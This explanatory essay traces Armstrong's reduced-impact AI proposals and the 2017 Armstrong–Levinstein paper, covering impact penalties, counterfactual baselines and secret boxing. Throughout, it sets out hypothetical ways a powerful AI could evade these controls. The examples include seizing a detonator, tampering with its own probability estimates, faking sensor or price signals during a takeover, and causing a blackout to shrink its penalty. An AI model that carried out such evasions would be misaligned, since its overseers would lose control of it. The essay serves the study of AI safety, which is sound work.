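# Reduced-impact AI: from Stuart Armstrong's forum proposals to the 2017 Armstrong–Levinstein paper

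## What reduced-impact AI is and how the proposals came about

Reduced-impact AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would carry out a task while leaving the rest of the world much as it would otherwise have been. Whatever the task, its designers would subtract a penalty for changing the world from the system's score. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), developed the idea from 2012 onwards in posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He then wrote a paper on it with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, also of FHI. The paper is usually dated to 2017, although the date on its title page is 2015. It uses the term "low impact" for what Armstrong called "reduced impact" in his posts.

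### Two ways to make a simple goal safe

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with three everyday instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would probably carry these out roughly as its owner intended. A very powerful one has more options, some of which satisfy the literal instruction better. It could turn the Earth's resources, and then those of other planets, into paperclips. It could shut down the internet to end the spam, or kill the patient to destroy every cancer cell in her body. The AI could do all this without malice or malfunction, because each instruction leaves out almost everything its author cares about, and an AI that follows it literally has no reason to spare what was left out.

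One answer is for the designer to add the missing parts, starting with "and don't kill anyone" and going on to clauses about imprisonment, happiness and free will. The list has to grow with the AI's power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, called the programme of spelling all this out "Friendly AI", and other researchers hope that an AI could learn it from feedback. Even a single rule can go badly wrong. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, for example, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Danaher (2014) argues in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that, because people come to harm all the time, a sufficiently powerful robot might put everyone into an artificial coma.

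Armstrong proposes penalising large changes of any kind instead of writing the list. An AI under such a penalty would make a few more paperclips, or kill a few cancer cells, and disturb nothing else. In his reference entry *low impact*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. A low-impact version would have a reason not to use self-replicating nanotechnology that kept replicating after all the cars were painted.

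Reduced-impact AI is attractive because its designers need not settle what people value. They do have to define a large change, which is difficult because, in a strict physical sense, every act changes the whole future. Even moving one atom has effects that spread. The proposal therefore relies on "important change" being easier to define than "good outcome". In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong presented it not as a permanent solution but mainly as a way to gain time to correct errors, improve security, and perhaps work towards a friendly AI from a first design that was not friendly. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still express much the same hope, that an AI would avoid drastic changes simply because they are large.

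In *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015), a LessWrong member asked why anyone would build a superintelligence and then put great effort into restraining it, when they could run a weaker system on a smaller computer. The objection is reasonable if the builders know how capable their system will be. Armstrong had already considered the case where they misjudge it in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013). He pointed out that an AI smarter than its builders expected would foresee more of the consequences of its actions, incur a larger penalty for them, and so be more likely to do nothing.

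### Utility, probability and the penalty

The proposals use a few ideas from decision theory. A "possible world" is one complete way things might go, past and future included. A utility function assigns a number to each possible world, with higher numbers for worlds the agent prefers. An agent never knows which world is actual, so it uses a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 across the possible worlds. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

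A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. If X is the event that the AI is successfully switched on and ¬X is the event that it is not, then P(A|X) is the probability of some fact A given that the AI is on. For example, A might be a rise in Shanghai share prices next Tuesday. If the AI estimates both P(A|X) and P(A|¬X) at 52%, then by its own estimate, switching it on makes no difference to the chance that those prices rise.

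Armstrong and Levinstein put the pieces together in one line:

U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, such as making a paperclip, R is the impact penalty, and the penalty weight μ sets how much impact counts against the goal. The AI maximises the total, U. The paper contains several candidate formulas for R. Most compare the AI's forecasts given X with its forecasts given ¬X.

A simple case from the 2013 post on domestication shows how the scheme works. The goal is worth 1 if at least one paperclip exists at the end and 0 otherwise, and the AI has three broad options. The figures are invented, and the u column shows expected values.

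| Option | u | R | U if μ = 0.0001 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build one paperclip and stop | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.950 | 0.93 | −1.05 |
| Take over the world to make sure of the paperclip | 0.9999 | 50 | 0.995 | −49.0 | −4,999.0 |

With μ at 1, the AI builds its paperclip and stops. At 0.0001, the penalty is too small to prevent takeover, which scores slightly higher because it makes the paperclip slightly more certain. At 100, the penalty outweighs the value of even the paperclip. On these figures, building the paperclip and stopping scores highest only while μ is between about 0.001 and 47.5. A different R could eliminate that range. If people noticed the paperclip and the consequences raised its penalty to 50, the same as takeover's, takeover would score higher at every value of μ.

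The example depends on a bounded goal, one whose value cannot rise past a ceiling. If u counted paperclips without limit, a takeover might yield 10²⁰ of them, and a penalty of 50 would be trivial. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want a bounded u whose maximum the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. They write that R has no such bound, but one of their own formulas for it is a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. In that case, deterrence has to come entirely from μ.

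Armstrong developed the equation in stages. In 2012 he described its two parts in words, using a goal that counted paperclips up to a thousand. In February 2013 he wrote a formula that subtracted R from a goal worth 0 or 1, and noted that R would have to be scaled properly. In November 2013 he made the weight explicit, writing it as λ where the paper has μ. Since the February formula, R has contained the AI's own probability estimates, whereas an ordinary utility function scores worlds, so U is not quite a utility function in the standard sense. A commenter on the February post pointed out that an AI able to tamper with its probability estimates could make the penalty vanish.

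### Why Armstrong gave up on satisficers

Armstrong had first looked at a simpler way to keep an agent's actions modest, which was to make it a satisficer. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, while a maximiser looks for the best plan. His example is an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, it has reached its target, so it has no need to convert the planet into more of them or to keep recounting the ten.

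In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer's restraint would not last if it could rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so expected utility is at least as high under a maximiser as under an otherwise equal satisficer. If a satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self, which may well be easier.

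A commenter named BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser. She has a target of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to exactly 9.

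Others in the thread were less convinced, since an agent that already expects to reach its target gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied only that the change would satisfy such an agent equally well. So the argument supports a weaker claim than the post's title: a satisficer generally has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, and sometimes has a reason to become one. Another commenter proposed building the cut-off into the utility function. Armstrong answered that this describes a maximiser with a bounded goal, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was only about terminology.

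Judging by the table above, a bounded maximiser is no safer by itself, since it has reason to use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain. A penalty removes that reason by lowering the maximiser's utility when it uses more resources. By February 2012 Armstrong was calling the satisficer the most obvious path to reduced impact, but also one that had "proved unlikely to work". He did not drop it entirely, and LessWrong's index page *Satisficer* lists three more of his posts from March 2015. In one he tried to construct a satisficer, but he soon recorded "big doubts" about the attempt in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015).

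### From forum posts to a paper

The work on impact penalties came out in instalments, and several other people had a hand in it.

- 16 February 2012. Armstrong asked LessWrong's readers for mathematical tools that could make "reduced impact" precise. He started from an observation about very capable opponents. Someone who sits down to play the chess computer Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can predict the result, because its goal is what matters. Conversely, if an AI has reduced impact, knowing its goal should tell us little about the future. He sketched four ways of measuring this and thanked the computer scientist Paul Christiano for help. In the comments Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty to minimise was a recipe for an AI that exerts a great deal of power, and Christiano defended the approach in part, though he too doubted that it would be widely useful.
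- 14 February 2013. The post on domestication turned one of the four sketches into a worked example. Armstrong called the example unrealistic and asked chiefly for reasons why it would fail.
- 11 November 2013. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013) he added an output channel, a route through which the AI may affect the world without penalty, so that it could supply the coordinates for a laser to destroy an incoming comet. Daniel Dewey, who had published on how an AI might learn what to value, found a flaw in the definition, and Armstrong corrected it.
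- 17 March 2014. Yudkowsky had visited FHI the previous November. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, described what the two of them came up with there: a test that compares the traces an AI leaves on the world with those of a harmless program computing the digits of the number e.
- March to July 2015. After a two-day solitary retreat Armstrong produced sixteen ideas for controlling AI, having first listed the stock replies that usually sink such proposals, "the AI is much smarter than us" among them. Posts in April and the following months dealt with getting large, useful results out of low-impact systems.

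Armstrong's February 2013 post presented reduced impact as what Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, called "domesticity", and its title refers to that word. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the following year, sorts the ways of shaping an AI's motives into four types. Direct specification writes the desired rules or values into the AI. Domesticity limits what the AI is motivated to interfere with. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out the right values. Augmentation starts from a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent. In the passage Danaher quotes, a domestic AI would "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". The usual example is an oracle, a system whose only goal is to answer questions correctly.

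Armstrong's version is narrower than Bostrom's domesticity in that he wanted a formula, while Bostrom described a family of designs. It is looser in that the formula penalises consequences and leaves the means open. The AI in the comet example can move freely and has all the tools it might need. Danaher's main worry about domesticity, that the AI's understanding of a minimal impact has to match ours, is in effect the problem of defining R. In *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion in LessWrong's reading group on the book, one participant was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity easier than specifying values directly. Bostrom himself had warned that an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips might cover the universe with computing equipment.

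The arXiv version of the paper is dated 30 May 2017, and people generally cite it by that year, but the title page is dated 2015. The title page lists Armstrong and Levinstein at FHI, and Armstrong also at MIRI. A footnote cites *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, which Armstrong posted on 6 July 2015, so the text cannot be older than that. If the title page is right, he and Levinstein finished the paper in the second half of 2015.

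A short link post, Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, introduces the paper as a write-up of "the various ideas we've had". The forum dates the post 23 May 2017, which is probably wrong, because the age shown on a reply by Vanessa Kosoy puts that reply around 2015 or 2016. Another post linked from Armstrong's index of control ideas appears under both 18 February 2016 and 24 May 2017, which looks like the result of moving older material between websites. In any case, the ideas in the paper are about two years older than its usual date.

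*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* consists of definitions and arguments. It proves no theorem and reports no experiment, and nobody had built a system of the kind it describes. Armstrong and Levinstein say they aim to make the definition of low impact rigorous, but they offer several rival definitions without choosing among them, and say of one that whether it will work "remains to be seen". They support their formulas with thought experiments and test them by looking for ways a clever AI might get around them. They write that a proof that no loopholes remain would be very useful, since repeated patching stops when people run out of objections, whether or not the design is safe.

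## The baseline: a world in which the AI was never switched on

An impact penalty needs a baseline, a course of events to compare with the AI's actual effects. The obvious choice is the world without the AI, but there are many such worlds. The builders might have run out of money, a war might have destroyed the laboratory, or somebody might have shown that the design could not work, and each leads to a different future. The AI also has to make the comparison while it is running, so it has to assume something it knows is false. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* Armstrong called this "asking for trouble".

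His answer was to have the designers make the AI's creation depend on a random event, such as whether a signal gets through, and define the world without the AI as the one in which that event went the other way. "What if the AI had not existed?" then becomes "What if this signal had failed?", which concerns one physical event at a known time and place.

Armstrong had already used this device in *Utility indifference* (2010), which considered an AI that sits next to explosives, with a person ready to set them off if it misbehaves. A capable AI would seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it valued both results of a random event X equally, and letting X set off the explosives with very high probability. The AI would then gain nothing by interfering with them. He preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss because its probability stays fixed whatever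 the AI learns, and because an AI that worked out in advance that one result was impossible would end up dividing zero by zero. Conditional probabilities have the same weakness. P(A|¬X) is the probability that A and ¬X both happen, divided by the probability of ¬X, so it is undefined if ¬X cannot happen.

Between 2012 and 2015 he changed both the event and what depends on it.

| Version | What the random event decides | Chance of failure (¬X) | What exists after a failure |
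|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Whether the disciple's code survives its journey down a wire | Small | A working master AI and no disciple |
| February 2013 | Whether the disciple receives its code at minute 30 | One half | A working master AI and an inactive disciple, until the box explodes at minute 60 |
| November 2013 | Whether a switch-on signal reaches the AI | Tiny | An AI that has never run |
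| The paper | Whether the signal gets through an unstable gas | Tiny | An AI that has never run |

### From two AIs to one

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a superintelligent "master" AI can only write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". The code travels down a wire, where a random event either lets it through unchanged (X) or erases it (¬X). If the code arrives, the disciple works in an open factory with no further precautions. While deciding what to write, the master forecasts the world once for each result and incurs a penalty for the difference between the forecasts. Because the master exists either way and does not yet know which result will occur, it never has to imagine a world without itself.

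The comparison is convenient, but it leaves out the master. If the master influenced the world by some route other than the code, the effect would appear in both forecasts and cancel out. In 2013 Armstrong avoided this problem by assuming that the master has no manipulators and can affect the world only through what it writes. In 2012 he had also set aside the effect on society of showing that such an AI works. He suggested that a commitment to run a million of these experiments might make any one of them matter less.

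In the February 2013 version, the experiment begins when the master is switched on inside a box. At minute 30, a random process either copies the code into the disciple or does nothing, with equal chances. If the disciple runs, it has half an hour and enough tools to make paperclips or to leave the box and take over the universe. At minute 60, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclips. A cloud of antimatter gas, moving chaotically around the box, scrambles any remaining traces. The penalty covers only the world from two hours after the start onward.

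Armstrong wanted the alternative to be "firmly in the future, and firmly probabilistic". Equal odds achieve that because neither result would surprise the master. They also waste half the runs, but that hardly mattered here, since the bomb made every run useless and Armstrong only wanted to know whether the AI would restrain itself.

A commenter proposed replacing the pair with a single AI that would model a world in which a resistor sat in its place, and measure its impact against that world. Armstrong replied that he would like to use something like this, but that specifying how the past could have gone differently seemed harder than specifying a random future event.

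Nine months later, in *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong had nevertheless moved to a single AI. An electron travels down a slightly noisy wire to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance of failing. The disciple is no longer needed, because the random event now determines whether the AI whose impact the designers want to limit is switched on. The designers also no longer have to assume that a master does no harm while it thinks. Everything the AI does, from its first calculation onwards, happens only in the world given X, not in the world given ¬X.

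The drawback is that the event now lies in the AI's past. A running AI has conclusive evidence that its signal arrived. If it uses that evidence, the probability of ¬X, in which the signal is blocked, is zero and the baseline is undefined. Armstrong therefore banned "anthropic reasoning", which here means drawing conclusions from one's own existence. The AI makes both forecasts from background knowledge about the world before it was switched on. It can then treat a blocked signal like any other physical situation and simulate what follows.

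Armstrong and Levinstein keep this arrangement and put an unstable gas in the signal's path. Informally, impact is low if the world given X is "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X. No complete world is possible under both, since the AI either runs in it or does not, so the comparison has to use coarse graining, which groups worlds that differ only in minor ways. They want the probability of X to be almost 1, because people who have built an AI will want to use it. This is not a problem mathematically. If ¬X becomes a thousand times less likely while everything else stays the same, the combination of A and ¬X also becomes a thousand times less likely, so P(A|¬X) does not change. Critics of the scheme pointed out that it causes larger problems in practice.

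### What the box is for

Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend putting the AI in a box. In most of the literature on AI safety, a box cuts the AI off from the outside world so that it cannot do damage. Their box is meant to stop people from seeing whether the AI is on, while the penalty is supposed to restrain the AI.

The switch-on has to be concealed because of how the two futures are compared. Suppose reporters watch it. If the signal arrives they write about a working superintelligence, and if it fails they write about a fiasco, so the two futures differ before the AI has done anything, and nothing it does afterwards can remove the difference. This could be dangerous if the penalty depends only on the largest difference between the forecasts, because once publicity has made that difference nearly as large as it can be, further changes add very little to the penalty. If the switch-on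 is secret, the only visible differences are those that result from the AI's decisions.

The antimatter cloud of February 2013 already had this purpose. Armstrong wrote that it was there to erase the effects of small changes, and that one should assume the AI was able to escape. In November he replaced the bomb and the cloud with a private room. After an hour, the AI's mind is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously.

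One reader asked how this was better than ordinary boxing. Armstrong conceded that for the moment a really well boxed AI and a reduced-impact one differed little, but said that his boxing was "epistemic" rather than physical. Another commenter explained that the difference might matter as AIs become more capable, because a more intelligent AI is harder to confine but should be better at leaving the world undisturbed if it wants to. That argument is fair if the AI really has that aim, which requires the comparison between X and ¬X to be sound.

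### What a failed signal reveals

The AI first has to find X. In 2012 Armstrong acknowledged that it would need a good enough picture of the world to locate the event, though he thought this simpler than the problems facing other ways of defining counterfactuals. When a commenter warned in November 2013 that the AI might misidentify X, or itself, he agreed that the whole method would then fail. For example, if the designers mean "the gas blocked the signal" but the AI's model instead contains "the log records a failed start", the AI might compare a world with an accurate log to one with a false log. Because it would be running in both, almost anything it did would appear to have no impact.

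Even an AI that identifies the right event can draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the discussion under the 2012 post, Armstrong gave the example of a politician who decides, in place of a random device, whether to let the code through, and who has promised to do so. If the code is erased anyway, something has probably gone wrong, and the AI might conclude that the politician is more likely to have a brain tumour. The politician's health then differs between the world given X and the world given ¬X, even though the AI has not affected it.

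This is the difference between a conditional and a causal comparison. A conditional comparison is based on what else is likely to be true if the signal failed, while a causal one is based on what would follow if an intervention blocked the signal and changed nothing before it. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability in the paper for simplicity, and say in a footnote that a causal or other counterfactual version might be preferable.

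The two can differ greatly. As an invented example, suppose that a severe solar storm occurs on one day in 1,000 and always causes a blackout, and that nothing else causes blackouts. The signal fails once in a million attempts on an ordinary day and once in 1,000 during a storm. Storms are rare, but failures are a thousand times more likely during them, so about half of all failures happen in a storm.

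| Comparison | Chance of a blackout if the signal succeeds | Chance of a blackout if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.1% | 50% |
| Causal | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under the conditional comparison, an AI that does nothing appears to have prevented many blackouts. It can reduce its penalty by causing a blackout with a probability of about a half, so that the world with the AI matches the world without it. The AI has no such incentive under the causal comparison, because blocking a signal does not cause a storm.

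If X is truly random and independent of everything that came before, the problem disappears and the two comparisons agree. Armstrong therefore said in the same discussion that he wanted X to be as random as possible, ideally through quantum randomness, and to reveal nothing about the world except its own value. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) generalised this approach to making whatever matters depend on a random event that the AI cannot manipulate. The event could be the outcome of a chaotic process, or a past result that somebody has recorded but not yet revealed. The unstable gas in the paper meets the standard only if its behaviour is unrelated to anything else the AI forecasts.

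A causal comparison would not solve everything either. Armstrong later illustrated the difficulties with a murder trial in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the accused had not. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal method, a juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to "did not happen". But the juror still remembers the journalist's remark and has to explain it. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the accused, so the juror acquits him for a reason the judge never intended. Ordinary conditioning has the same fault, and if the accused has a gang tattoo, the juror may also have to invent a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep.

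An AI that supposes its signal failed is in much the same position as this juror. If it remembers anything from after the switch-on, it has to explain how it can be running. Restricting it to earlier knowledge avoids that, but Daniel Dewey found that the difficulty returns once the AI can send a message. A sensible message in a world where the signal failed suggests that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, switched the AI on, so ¬X no longer means that the AI was off. Armstrong corrected this by specifying that in the ¬X world random fluctuations in a gas had typed the message.

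Another commenter doubted that the correction would be enough. The probability that noise produces a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹. By comparison, it is quite plausible that aliens set the output as a prank, or that the AI lives in a simulation. An AI that adopted one of these explanations would keep its impact low in a world unlike ours. For example, if it believed that only its immediate surroundings were simulated, it might see no harm in destroying everything else. Replying to the 2015 recipe, Paul Christiano made the same complaint more generally. He argued that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, so the designers can safely make ¬X only so rare.

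### When people try again

Christiano thought a second problem was more serious. The baseline depends on what people do after a device that almost never fails has failed, and they may well not behave normally. If a switch-on signal fails, they are likely to check the wiring and press the button again. The world given ¬X then contains the same AI, started a little later.

Retrying after a failed start can hide an impact of any size. Suppose an AI takes over the world whenever it runs. Compared with a world that has no AI, it raises the probability of a takeover from 0 to 1. If people respond to 99% of failed starts by trying again, the probability of a takeover given ¬X is already 0.99, and the AI appears to add only 0.01. If they keep trying until a start succeeds, it appears to add nothing.

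Waiting longer between attempts does not solve this. If the next attempt would come three months later, the AI can delay its changes until the fourth month, when its replacement in the baseline would be causing the same ones. Switching to a different kind of AI after a failure does not solve it either. If that AI is safe, the builders hardly needed the first one. If it is unsafe, the baseline is itself a disaster, and the penalty gives the first AI a reason to reproduce it.

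A commenter had raised part of this in 2012, pointing out that an AI which switches itself off is not neutral, since its makers will go on to build another prototype. Another participant replied that they would do the same after a random erasure, so the AI would incur no penalty for doing nothing. That is correct, and it means the AI can always avoid a penalty, but the baseline is still not a world without AI. Yudkowsky's entry *low impact* describes a version in which two AIs share a task and each would take over all of it if the other dropped out. Each can reason that the task would get done without it, so its own impact is close to zero, even though their combined impact is very large. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing this.

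Armstrong and Levinstein mention the repeated attempts in a footnote, which cites two of Armstrong's posts from March 2015 and leaves the details for another time. In *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015), Armstrong proposed sending the signal through two random events in a row. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time, and the second, X, fails with a tiny probability ε. People cannot tell which of the two blocked a signal, but the AI can, and it still uses ¬X as its baseline.

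When a start fails, people therefore blame Y. The probability that Y blocked the signal is 0.01, and the probability that the signal passed Y and then failed at X is 0.99ε. Given that it failed somewhere, the chance that Y was responsible is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε were one in a million, people would be about 99.99% sure that they had seen an ordinary one-in-a-hundred failure, so they would have no reason to doubt their whole understanding of the world. Since such a failure is reasonably likely, they would also have had good reason to plan for it and might have committed in advance not to try again immediately.

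The proposal deals well with panic, but it deals with repeated attempts only as far as people keep their commitments. If they promise to wait a year, the baseline is without the AI for a year. The proposal also doesn't answer Christiano's first objection, since the AI still has to reason about a one-in-a-million event. Christiano preferred to condition on events that are reasonably likely. Since the arrangement already loses one start in a hundred to Y, the designers could perhaps use Y's failure as the baseline and drop the rarer event.

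The other post, *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), is about a different problem, "acausal trade", in which agents that never have any contact cooperate because each expects the other, reasoning in the same way, to do its part. In Armstrong's example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Clippy can make either one paperclip or ten staples, and Stapley can make either one staple or ten paperclips. They reason identically, so each expects the other to choose as it does, and both cooperate by making the item the other values.

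Armstrong breaks this up by subtracting E(p|¬X), the expected value of p if Clippy had never been switched on, from Clippy's utility p. He does the same for Stapley.

| What both agents do | Clippy's utility p | Expected p if Clippy is never switched on | Clippy's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make their own item | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Because Stapley cannot know whether Clippy exists, it would make the ten paperclips anyway, and Clippy no longer gets credit for them. Clippy gets credit only for the one it makes itself, and the cooperation ends. A commenter objected that this merely moved the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of X. The reply was that events seem much easier to define than identity, which is the reasoning behind the whole approach.

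When people try again after ¬X, the replacement is a copy of the first AI. An AI that expects its copy to choose as it does can treat its own decision to take over as also determining what happens in the ¬X world. In the discussion of Armstrong's recipe, Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, had asked whether an agent that imagines itself acting differently should imagine its copy doing so as well. Armstrong answered that he was concerned with events that could have turned out otherwise, not with the agent's own decisions. But if people try again, what happens after ¬X depends on what a copy decides.

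Armstrong and Levinstein say only that the method could be adapted. Applying it unchanged would not be enough, because the subtraction changes the goal u, whereas the repeated attempt distorts the penalty R. If a second start is certain, the adjusted goal and the penalty are both about zero whether the AI takes over, makes a single paperclip or does nothing. The AI would then have no particular reason to take over or to refrain. To restore the penalty, the designers would have to make the AI forecast a world in which the signal fails and nobody tries again. If people would in fact try again, no random event produces that world, so the designers would once more have to describe an imaginary one.

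## Penalties on changes in what the future is likely to hold

Once a baseline is chosen, the AI has two forecasts, one of the world given X and one of the world given ¬X. The penalty R must express the difference between them as a number. *The mathematics of reduced impact* contains three broad ideas for this. The AI could sort possible worlds into groups and compare how likely each group is, work out how much a forecaster would gain from learning that the AI is on, or compare the overall shapes of the two forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein kept all three ideas in their 2017 paper but changed the details, in some cases importantly.

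### Why exact worlds cannot be compared

The obvious calculation adds up the absolute difference between P(w|X) and P(w|¬X) over every possible world w. Two identical forecasts would give 0. But no complete world is possible under both X and ¬X, so the differences add up to the total probability of both forecasts, which is 2 whether the AI makes one paperclip or converts the planet into paperclips.

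Yudkowsky's *low impact* describes the general failure. If every action already incurs the largest possible penalty, the penalty lowers the score of every option by the same amount, and the AI chooses as if there were no penalty. He adds that the failure might appear late. A weak AI with a crude model of its surroundings may think that most of its actions leave most things untouched, so the penalty works in training. A more capable AI would realise that everything it does affects every particle within reach, and the penalty would stop working, perhaps after the AI had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

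A strict comparison would count all the AI's trivial physical effects, even if the description left out the AI itself. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been.

Impact could also be measured by counting the differences between two worlds instead of asking whether they match. A commenter on the 2012 post suggested trying this in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The AI would control a 5-by-5 patch, and its impact would be the number of squares on the board that differed between a run with the AI and a run without it. Armstrong thought this might work in theory but would probably be too chaotic to be much use, since one changed square can soon alter squares all over the board. He wanted to decide in advance which differences count.

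### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong's solution was to describe each world by its answers to a very long list of questions and to ignore everything else about it. His examples in 2012 included every country's GDP, the volume of sewage in every city's pipes, the ticket prices of travelling circuses, the quantity of pesticide that strawberry growers use, and the number of lolcats (captioned pictures of cats) that people view each minute. Worlds with very similar answers belong to the same group, W. A group can contain worlds with the AI as well as worlds without it, so its probability need not be zero in either forecast. The penalty is the sum of the gaps over all the groups:

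R = Σ |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)|

The post called this method "twenty (million) questions". When Armstrong defended it in the comments, the number was 20 billion, and the paper uses that figure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest questions about the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They write V_w for the full list of answers in world w, and worlds with the same list form one "cell". Answers that vary continuously, such as air pressure, need to be divided into sensible ranges.

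The AI has to estimate the two probabilities separately before it subtracts one from the other. Suppose that switching it on would make a hurricane strike in a different place, but it can't predict where. Each town then has the same chance of a hurricane given X as given ¬X, so the differences are zero. If the AI instead estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, it would expect a large one, because some town would be hit that would otherwise have escaped. Armstrong therefore specified in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the estimates come first. In the paper, he and Levinstein add that the AI's limited foresight helps, because small accidental effects tend to be lost in its uncertainty while the results of a deliberate plan are not.

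The AI only has to forecast the answers, so nobody has to measure them. The questions don't have to be well defined either. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept the signal on a particular wire as a definition of the Shanghai closing numbers. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but the AI would sort worlds by that signal in the same way under both forecasts. But the designers have to leave out questions too closely connected with X. For example, they could not use the AI's electricity consumption, though they could use the whole county's if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

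A loose definition is harmless only if the AI does not exploit it. A commenter in 2012 argued that an AI told to preserve the concentration of iron in the atmosphere might preserve the sensor reading instead. Armstrong replied that iron and position can be defined in basic physical terms, which is much easier than defining love, but he conceded that the method would probably fail if the AI lacked a decent picture of the world. The wire in the paper has the same weakness, since an AI that controlled it could transmit normal-looking prices during a takeover.

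Armstrong's main defence was the number of questions. He wrote that he was certain he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but would not know where to begin with a few million constraints on natural and artificial processes. A commenter answered with the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. The commenter also imagined a group of people building such a network of constraints and a much more intelligent person trying to get around it. He guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success, so with an attempt every few days the network would last no more than a year. Armstrong said he did not know what would happen, but thought the idea could be tested on toy problems.

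The penalty also depends on when the worlds are compared. To keep an AI from seizing the world with nanotechnology and then rearranging it to look normal, Armstrong proposed taking the largest penalty at any single moment. Someone pointed out that this penalty would be enormous, because the world in a hundred million years will look very different even if everything goes well. They suggested giving later times less weight. The paper's formula includes neither a maximum over time nor a weighting. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control and then set every variable to any value, and say that the aim is to catch the AI before it begins. To do that, the list would have to include answers dated to the early stages of a takeover as well as to its end.

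### What the paper's formula measures

In place of the sum over groups, Armstrong and Levinstein use the largest gap for any one cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the constraints with a drawing of a box in a space that has one dimension for each variable. The world without the AI is a point inside the box, and the AI has to stay within the walls. The number of cells in the space grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect the difficulty of finding a harmful way around the constraints to grow fairly rapidly too, because the AI must satisfy all of them at once.

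A small calculation, not in the paper, shows that the formula does something else. Suppose the list has only 20 yes/no features, all independent and equally likely to be yes or no. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cells, each with a probability of about 0.00000095 without the AI. If the AI fixes ten of the features at yes and leaves the others alone, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cells remain possible, each with a probability of 1/1,024.

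The largest gap for any cell is 1/1,024 − 1/1,048,576, or about 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI has incurred almost no penalty for taking complete control of half the features. The 2012 sum is about 2.0, close to its maximum. The chance of a yes on each fixed feature has risen from 0.5 to 1, the largest change possible from an even chance.

Adding more features makes the result worse. If the list had 1,000 features of the same kind and the AI fixed the same ten, the largest gap for any cell would fall to about 10⁻²⁹⁸, while the sum would stay at about 2.0 and the largest change in a single feature at 0.5. Each cell is a complete set of answers, and when the list is long, every complete set is extremely improbable with or without the AI. A cell's gap can be large only if the AI makes one complete set of answers likely or prevents one that was already likely.

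A larger penalty weight μ could compensate for small values of R, but not for values in the wrong order. Suppose that one of the 20 features is whether anyone is alive, and that without the AI the answer is certainly yes. If the AI kills everyone and leaves the other 19 features as unpredictable as before, no cell's probability changes by more than 0.0000019. If it spares everyone but fixes ten of the other features, which might be coin tosses, some cells' probabilities change by about 0.002. The formula therefore penalizes fixing ten coin tosses about a thousand times as much as human extinction, whatever the value of μ.

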